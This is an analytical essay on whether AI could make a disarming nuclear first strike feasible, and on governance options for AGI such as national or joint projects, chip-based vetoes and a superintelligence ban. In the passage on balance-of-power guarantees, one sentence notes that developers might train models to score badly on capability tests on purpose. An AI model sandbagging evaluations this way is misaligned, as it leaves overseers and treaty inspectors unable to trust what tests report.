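Strategists call a nuclear attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". Suppose the rival has 100 warheads and the attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, one warhead survives. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one survives is about 63 percent. The table gives this chance of survival for other arsenal sizes and levels of reliability.

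| Chance of destroying each warhead | 20 warheads | 100 warheads | 600 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 45% |

The attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each warhead to have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100. If missile defence stopped nine in ten of the warheads that survived a 99 percent reliable strike, each warhead would have a one in a thousand chance of getting through, as in the bottom row. The attacker would still run a 10 percent risk of losing at least one city to an arsenal of 100.

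Many real warheads are kept together, so they tend to survive or be destroyed as a group. Suppose the rival keeps its 100 warheads on five submarines, and the attacker sinks each submarine with a probability of 0.99. The chance that any warheads survive falls to 5 percent, but if any do, the attacker faces at least 20. A single error can also affect every strike. If there is a 5 percent chance that decoys have fooled the attacker's whole tracking system, the risk of retaliation is at least 5 percent, however good the missiles are.

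The attacker also cannot find out how likely it is to succeed. To be 95 percent confident that a method works at least 99 percent of the time, engineers would need about 300 successful tests in a row, and for 99.95 percent they would need nearly 6,000. Nobody can rehearse sinking another country's submarines, and Fearon doubts that simulations can replace real tests, because simulations rest on assumptions that nobody can check. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported complete certainty about where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

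### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker that missed one would gain very little.

AI might find submarines by combining faint signals, such as sonar readings, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, which could look for wakes at night and through cloud. Other satellites would use lasers to detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Because satellites would reveal a submarine only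 temporarily, underwater drones would then have to follow it.

The drones are a weak point in this plan. Most current drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number. A defender could jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or attack drones that came close to its coast, where Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies cannot go.

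Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That forecast might not hold if research sped up sharply. OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. Twenty years of ordinary progress would then take two, while navies would still be planning their submarines decades ahead. However, faster research would also help the countries hiding their submarines, if they had similar AI.

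Mobile launchers, the large trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles, are easier to find. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more images than analysts can study, and AI is good at searching images. Speed matters because a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite loses sight of it, if it can drive in any direction. If AI cut that delay to three minutes, the area would shrink to about 20 square kilometres, and the attacker could cover it with far fewer warheads.

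The countermeasures are cheap, though, and none requires AI as good as the attacker's. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, move launchers under heavy cloud or hide them in tunnels. Doubling a launcher's speed would quadruple the search area. In a crisis the defender could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, although this would be very provocative.

### Shooting down the missiles

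An attacker with near-perfect missile defence would not have to find all of its rival's missiles before striking. Its system would need to detect each launch, track hundreds of objects moving through space at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit the warheads, all within about half an hour. AI could help predict paths and recognise decoys, but it would need data on real decoys, which rivals keep secret and could falsify during missile tests.

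Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Rivals could overwhelm it with more missiles and decoys, or use weapons that change course unpredictably. Fearon adds that even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. A desperate government might smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

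### Disabling the command systems

The third approach leaves the weapons intact but stops anyone from ordering their use. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help an attacker find flaws in the software, blind the warning sensors or interrupt the transmission of orders.

Fearon replies that governments can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly, and protect radio messages with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. Disconnected systems can still be infected. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached a plant with no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. But a successful cyberattack on a command system would probably cause only a temporary failure, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or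 overthrow the government before the system recovered.

Crews might also be able to fire some weapons without a working command system. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, so an attacker that cut off communication from London would still have to find the submarines to rule out a counterattack.

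### Could AI make the countermeasures unaffordable?

Pimpale thinks a first strike has been out of reach mainly because of its cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence always loses. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage. He expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

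But his example requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold one would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even that would be difficult, judging by the financial figures he gives for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that the prices of components also include a lot of engineering work. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Even so, decoys could undo much of the saving. If each missile released nine convincing decoys and the defence had to shoot at all ten objects,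 ten interceptors at $100,000 each would cost as much as the missile.

A country with ten times its rival's income could afford to spend $10 for every $1 the rival spent, so growth could threaten nuclear deterrence unless the rival's countermeasures remained very cheap. Netting and decoy trucks probably would remain cheap enough, but new submarines would not. This is another weakness in Fearon's argument that even massive growth would not give a country a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear rival.

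A leader would also need to finish before its rival adapted. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union adapted slowly, but according to Winter-Levy the American advantage never made a splendid first strike possible. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would be hard to hide, so a rival would probably have years of warning. On balance, the evidence favours Fearon as long as progress leaves rivals that much time. If an intelligence explosion compressed decades of research and construction into a year or two, Pimpale's case would be much stronger.

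### What cyber capability shows about national power

Cyber operations are better current evidence than submarine hunting because AI systems can already carry them out, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Pimpale points out that Anthropic's Mythos can find vulnerabilities, but he thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a nuclear warning system outright. He expects AI instead to confuse or delay such a system, or make its operators trust it less.

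A lead in cyber skill does not seem to last long at present. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, so a state might have less than a year to exploit an advantage before almost anyone could download a similar model. Defenders can also use the best models.

Success in simulated attacks is better evidence that a model can help with espionage, theft and sabotage, where cyber capability is already valuable, than that it can reliably disarm a country. If a model breaks into 30 percent of the networks it attacks, a spy who tries ten networks and needs to enter only one will succeed 97 percent of the time. A general who needs all ten to fail at once will succeed about six times in a million. Even if the model's success rate rose to 95 percent, the general's chance would be only 60 percent.

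Simulations also leave out much of what matters in a war. Researchers can reset a simulated network and try again, while a real defender who notices an intrusion may change the system, look for other intruders or retaliate. To attack a nuclear command system, a state would probably have to stay inside it undetected for a long time. The state could not test its malware on the real network, and any model of the network would be only as accurate as the information its spies had gathered. A simulation also cannot show whether a blackout would make a government surrender or become more determined to fight.

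Fearon suggests that cyber weapons might slightly discourage war. If each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work. The danger would be greater if only one side could remove intruders from its own systems while disabling the other's. That side might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least briefly.

### Why belief can matter more than the advantage

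The United States and China could frighten each other even if they agreed on every fact, because a government considering a first strike has to be almost certain that it will work, while a government that fears one may act on a small suspicion. If Chinese leaders thought there was a 5 percent chance that the United States could soon destroy their whole arsenal, they would have good reason to respond, although no sensible American president would attack on such odds.

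Pimpale expects frightened states to build more warheads, target each other's satellites and chip industries, and rely more on *launch on warning*, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. These measures are dangerous whether or not the feared advantage exists. If launch on warning created a 0.5 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be almost 10 percent.

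Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a first strike just because the odds had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first. He and Rendall and colleagues are concerned that beliefs about AI could make such a crisis worse even if those beliefs were wrong. Frelinger and Mueller think beliefs also drive the race to AGI, because states expect the first to get it to have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

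Rivals may also overestimate what a lead in AI can do. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that if policymakers understood how hard it would be to turn AGI into a decisive advantage, they would have less reason to race in secret or attack one another's projects. But a government that leads in AI may not want its rivals to understand this, because rivals who believe it could disarm them might make concessions that it could never have won by force. They might also put their missiles on higher alert, which would leave the leader in more danger than if it had admitted that its advantage was useless.

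## How private, national and shared control would each change the balance

A state that fears a rival's AI but cannot measure its capabilities will look at who controls the leading project. Control affects how large the lead becomes, who can buy the system and whose orders it follows. But for other states, a change of owner probably matters less than whether anyone outside the leading country can use the system or stop it.

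### RAND's eight scenarios

In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, RAND researchers Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) described four possibilities for who might control AI: American firms, the American government, Chinese organisations that take the world by surprise, or a consortium of governments and companies. They warned that an American government takeover could start an arms race, as other governments launched their own programmes for fear of being left behind.

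Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, asked instead how many actors would be in the lead. They crossed the answer with four possible outcomes, which gave eight scenarios:

| | Helps the United States | Helps its adversaries | Weakens both | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
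| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Cold War 2", the United States and China try to keep chips and research from each other, but both build roughly equivalent AGI. The scenario counts as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. AGI remains so expensive that few others can build it, and both countries try to lock the rest of the world into their own systems.

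In "The New '90s", American companies build AGI in a very close partnership with their government. AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development and limits the technology's spread. Other countries build AGI more than a year later and are years behind in using it. The United States can then decide who gets access, and its position is much like the one it held after the Cold War.

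In "The Corked Bottle", an accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty. They agree to restrict AGI development and let inspectors monitor their data centres. But verification is patchy, and the United States and China secretly keep funding the work. Each watches the other for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or sudden growth, and the treaty is always close to collapse.

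Pavel and colleagues tested and revised their scenarios in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They chose extreme outcomes over likely ones and say the scenarios are not predictions. The United States comes out ahead in two of the eight scenarios, but that proportion doesn't indicate how likely it is to do so.

The scenarios also cannot isolate the effect of centralised control. "The New '90s" has fewer leading actors than the coalition scenario, but in it AI also favours attackers and the United States depends less on its allies. Any of these differences could explain why the American lead is larger.

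Scenarios can help expose the assumptions behind a plan. "The New '90s" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" both begin with a growing American lead and restrictions on China's access to chips. In the first, China falls behind without a war. In the second, it fears permanent decline and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. A plan that aims for the first outcome needs a reason to expect that China would not react as it does in the second.

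### Four ways to organise development

RAND's "one actor" could be a firm or a government, so its grid does not show whether ownership matters. Comparing four arrangements for the leading country does more to answer that question.

The first is roughly today's arrangement, in which private firms compete and the government regulates them. The second is *open global investment*, which Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* as an alternative to nationalisation. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell.

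Bostrom would allow different classes of share, with one, ten or a thousand votes each. Suppose a company has 990 shares with one vote each and ten with a thousand each. If foreigners own half the one-vote shares, they receive 49.5 percent of the profits but have only 4.5 percent of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are illustrative, and he would ideally spread votes widely too, but an international company with such share classes could leave control with a few founders.

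Aschenbrenner expects a national project, which would put development under one government. A joint project would divide control among several. It might resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and run, or Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. Intelsat's members invested in the network, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is the better model because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

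The entries in this table are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| | Competing private firms | Open global investment | National project | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of lead | Months | Months, or more if one firm absorbs the others | Potentially the largest | Small unless members close their other projects |
| Protection of weights | Uneven | Uneven, and harder if data centres are spread abroad | Potentially the best | Difficult with staff from many countries |
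| Alarm caused to rivals | Moderate | Slightly lower | Highest | Low for members, high for excluded rivals |
| Other states' dependence | High, but with a choice of suppliers | High, with a share of the profits | Highest | Lower for members |
| Concentration of power | Moderate, unless one firm pulls away | Moderate with several firms, high with one | Highest | Shared among governments, but with a possible monopoly |

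### How much lead a merger would buy

A national project could combine the compute of the five largest American laboratories. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times what OpenAI had. If larger training runs and better algorithms together have the same effect as multiplying compute by 12 to 15 each year, then 3.5 times the compute is worth about six months of progress. The project would gain this only once, and a six-month delay while researchers moved to a secure site could cancel it out.

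Secrecy might add more to the American lead in models than the merger did, because it would slow imitation and distillation. Government protection would also make theft harder. But a project that kept its best model secret would stop American companies from using that model. If Ding is right about adoption, the United States could increase its lead in models while losing some of the economic benefit. "The New '90s" avoids this problem by assuming that the government limits the spread of AI while companies of every size still deploy it.

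A private company could achieve much the same merger. In the single-company version of Bostrom's proposal, the government could waive competition law so that the company could buy its rivals. The company's lead would then be about as large as a national project's. It would also carry much of the same danger, because Cotra's fear of a firm that outgrows the state depends on one firm pulling far ahead. A single company could more easily pause for safety work, while several would limit one another's power, and Bostrom takes no side on which would be better.

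### What foreign shareholders would get

Bostrom's best argument is that nationalisation would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence. He compares the arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. An American national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment is somewhat more equal by this measure, though still extremely unequal.

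He also expects shareholding to make rival countries a little less desperate to race, because their governments and wealthy citizens would gain from the American project's success and have some say in it. But he accepts that China would probably still run its own projects, because the United States might refuse to export the best systems.

The events of June 2026 suggest that this refusal would matter more than the profits. The American order cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 regardless of what they owned, so even a foreign investor in Anthropic would have lost access. A share of the profits provides income, but it would not help a defence ministry whose rival had much better AI.

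Property rights are also least reliable in the crisis that rivals fear most. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Chinese leaders would have good reason to expect similar treatment of their shares in a war over Taiwan. Bostrom recognises this problem and suggests putting data centres in several countries so that the United States could not seize everything at once, but this would also make theft easier.

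His strongest safeguard is a remote switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the centres down. The US government would have to accept that foreigners could switch off computers on which its own defence might depend.

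Open investment needs the fewest new institutions of the four arrangements. Bostrom notes that investors can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, though small groups hold the controlling stakes. But without the switch or guaranteed access, open investment would change who gets rich from AI more than it would change the balance of power.

### Who would run a joint project

A joint project could give other states real influence, but Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets if its staff came from many countries and some perhaps had diplomatic protection. It would also need a lot of public money and might move too slowly to compete. It would not automatically replace other projects either. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat by building their own satellite system, Intersputnik.

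William MacAskill thinks a joint project is worthwhile mainly if it has a monopoly on AGI development and makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He develops this idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which uses Intelsat as its model. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban the training of frontier models outside it. Votes would be allocated by ownership, and the United States would hold 52 percent. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) describes the proposal as closer to work in progress than a finished plan.

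With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could decide anything that needed a simple majority. If training a much larger model needed two-thirds, it would have to win over partners with about another 15 percent. The partners' influence would therefore depend more on the voting rules than on whether the project was called international. Even a two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States if the data centres and most of the researchers were there, since the American government could take over the project and continue alone.

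The project would still offer some protection against dictatorship. During the Manhattan Project, only a few congressional leaders knew about the bomb, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he succeeded Franklin Roosevelt as president. Hiding an AI project's work from allied governments would be much harder if they had inspectors inside it.

China would probably see a project run by democracies as an alliance against it. It might alarm Beijing more than an American project would, because it would combine American compute with Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory. Including China would reduce the alarm but increase the fear of espionage. Bostrom considers it a remote possibility that China and the United States would close their own projects in favour of a shared one. He adds that if they became frightened enough to do so, they might also accept a less ambitious arrangement.

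### Building vetoes into chips

Every form of shared control has a commitment problem, because the leading state might break the agreement once its AI is strong enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chips to enforce the agreement.

One proposed design would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which would check everything that went in or out. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could prove that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact amount. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule.

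States could veto large training runs through the chips themselves. The chips would add up the computation used across a run and, before the total passed an agreed limit, check for digital signatures from the states whose approval the rules required. If a signature was missing, the chips would stop. To keep the rules current, each chip might also have to install an approved update every three months or shut down.

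Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, also describe a simpler veto, in which each group of states could disable much of the other's compute by refusing to renew its operating licences. They do not expect governments to use it often. It is meant to give a state that is falling behind enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, so that the weaker state does not have to threaten sabotage.

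A veto is one of several possible *balance-of-power guarantees* meant to stop one state from getting too far ahead. States could limit the size of training runs, but better algorithms would still let them do more with the same computation. They could cap each country's total compute, which would need only careful tracking of chips. They could also cap models' scores on tests, but developers might train models to score badly on purpose. Other options are to require the leading state to share its best models, or to agree to limit the size of their armed forces.

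The leading state would prefer to give a *sovereignty guarantee*, a promise that its AI would not threaten other states' survival. It might agree not to build advanced missile defences, for example, but could otherwise keep its lead. A state that is behind has good reason to reject this offer, because it might be too weak to object by the time someone invented an unforeseen weapon. It should instead bargain for a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has leverage.

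### Why the chips might not be enough

Nobody would trust the chips without trusting their designers. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in an AI chip could be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the device would lock if their outputs differed. This would raise the cost, perhaps from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price.

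Inspectors would also have to catch tampering in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one device in a thousand. If a state had compromised 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance would be over 99 percent for 5,000 devices, but only 0.1 percent for a single device. Inspections could expose a secret programme that needed thousands of altered chips, but they would be much worse at protecting model weights, because a thief might need only one altered chip to steal them.

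Another gap is that existing chips lack the safeguards. The world had about 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If total compute doubled each year and every new chip had the safeguards, the old chips would provide an eighth of the compute after three years. But they could still train the models of 2025, and perhaps much better ones as algorithms improved. Petrie and colleagues accept that their design could govern only the most compute-intensive AI.

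The political obstacles may be greater. The country with the largest lead would give up the most by joining the agreement. A state that makes its own chips could leave by making new ones without safeguards, though other states would have some time to react. A state that secretly found a way around the rules could gain a huge advantage, especially if it used its veto to stop others from changing them.

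Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when states would keep such an agreement. They think it could be stable if cheating gives a state no more than a 75 percent chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race has at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and governments value winning no more than about one and a half times as much as the existing balance.

As a rough calculation, suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as complying. If the state's leaders value winning at 2, cheating is worth 1.35 and they cheat. If faster detection also reduces their chance of winning to 50 percent, cheating is worth 0.9 and they comply. Fast detection could therefore preserve the agreement even among governments that value winning fairly highly.

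### What middle powers could gain together

Middle powers could pool their compute to build an alternative to the leader's AI. Europe's planned gigafactories (1.25 million H100-equivalents), South Korea's order from Nvidia (about 650,000, if each chip equals two and a half H100s) and India's national programme (38,000) would together provide about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had in December 2025. But most of these chips are not yet running, many users will want them, and the leaders' training runs grow four- to fivefold each year. A coalition could probably build a useful backup but would struggle to match the leading models.

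Control over the chip supply strengthens the bargaining position of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States cannot deny rivals the chips they need without help from its allies. These four countries could ask for guaranteed access to the best American models in return for enforcing those restrictions and continuing to supply American companies.

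The chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could make that access much more secure. An American developer could put its model on protected chips in, say, the Netherlands. The Dutch could use it privately, the developer could not withdraw it, and nobody could copy the weights unless they defeated the safeguards. The model would keep running even after an order like the one of June 2026.

The model would still become outdated, so the deal would have to cover its successors. The allies' leverage could last, because American developers need new chips every year. A government that refused to share this year's model would risk losing part of next year's chip supply. A regular exchange of models for chips would be more credible than a single promise about the distant future.

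The threat would work only if the allies acted together. South Korea has little leverage by itself, and Taiwan would endanger the American support it needs against China if it restricted exports alone. Washington could also offer one country a better deal for leaving the coalition. Pavel and colleagues warn that such divisions would undermine the allies' export controls too, so the United States has its own reason to keep them satisfied.

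### Banning superintelligence

Some campaigners think nobody should develop superintelligence, because nobody could control it. In Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on its development. Under this proposal, the United States would first ban it at home, then negotiate a treaty requiring each member to stop development on its own territory. Members would use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence to deter anyone else from developing it.

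Miotti argues that governments could enforce a ban because advanced chips depend on a few companies, chiefly TSMC, ASML and Nvidia. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Pavel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control. The concentration of advanced chipmaking favours Miotti's view for now, though he expects enforcement to become harder as algorithms and hardware improve.

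The treaty would need a limit that inspectors could measure, probably on training compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually to hold capability steady. After three years, the limit would be less than 4 percent of the original. Negotiators would have to agree on these cuts in advance or reopen the treaty every year.

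A ban on superintelligence would preserve much of today's ranking of states. The United States would keep its advantage in compute and ordinary AI, and China would no longer have to fear that an American superintelligence could disarm it. Both would give up the chance of winning outright. That loss would seem largest to a government that expected to win, so Trump's administration is unlikely to initiate the treaty.

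Miotti compares banning superintelligence to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that no country has used one in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and fear of retaliation may explain much of that restraint. A ban on superintelligence would require the strongest states to give up a weapon before anyone had it. This might be easier than disarming, because they would have nothing to dismantle, but they would be less sure what they were giving up.

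Support for a ban already crosses some political divisions. In late 2025 Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for one. Miotti also reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada want binding limits. None of these people can commit the United States or China to a ban. The proposed penalties would work best against countries that depend on foreign chips. If the United States or China refused to stop, the other countries in the agreement might have to choose between accepting its lead and attacking its data centres.
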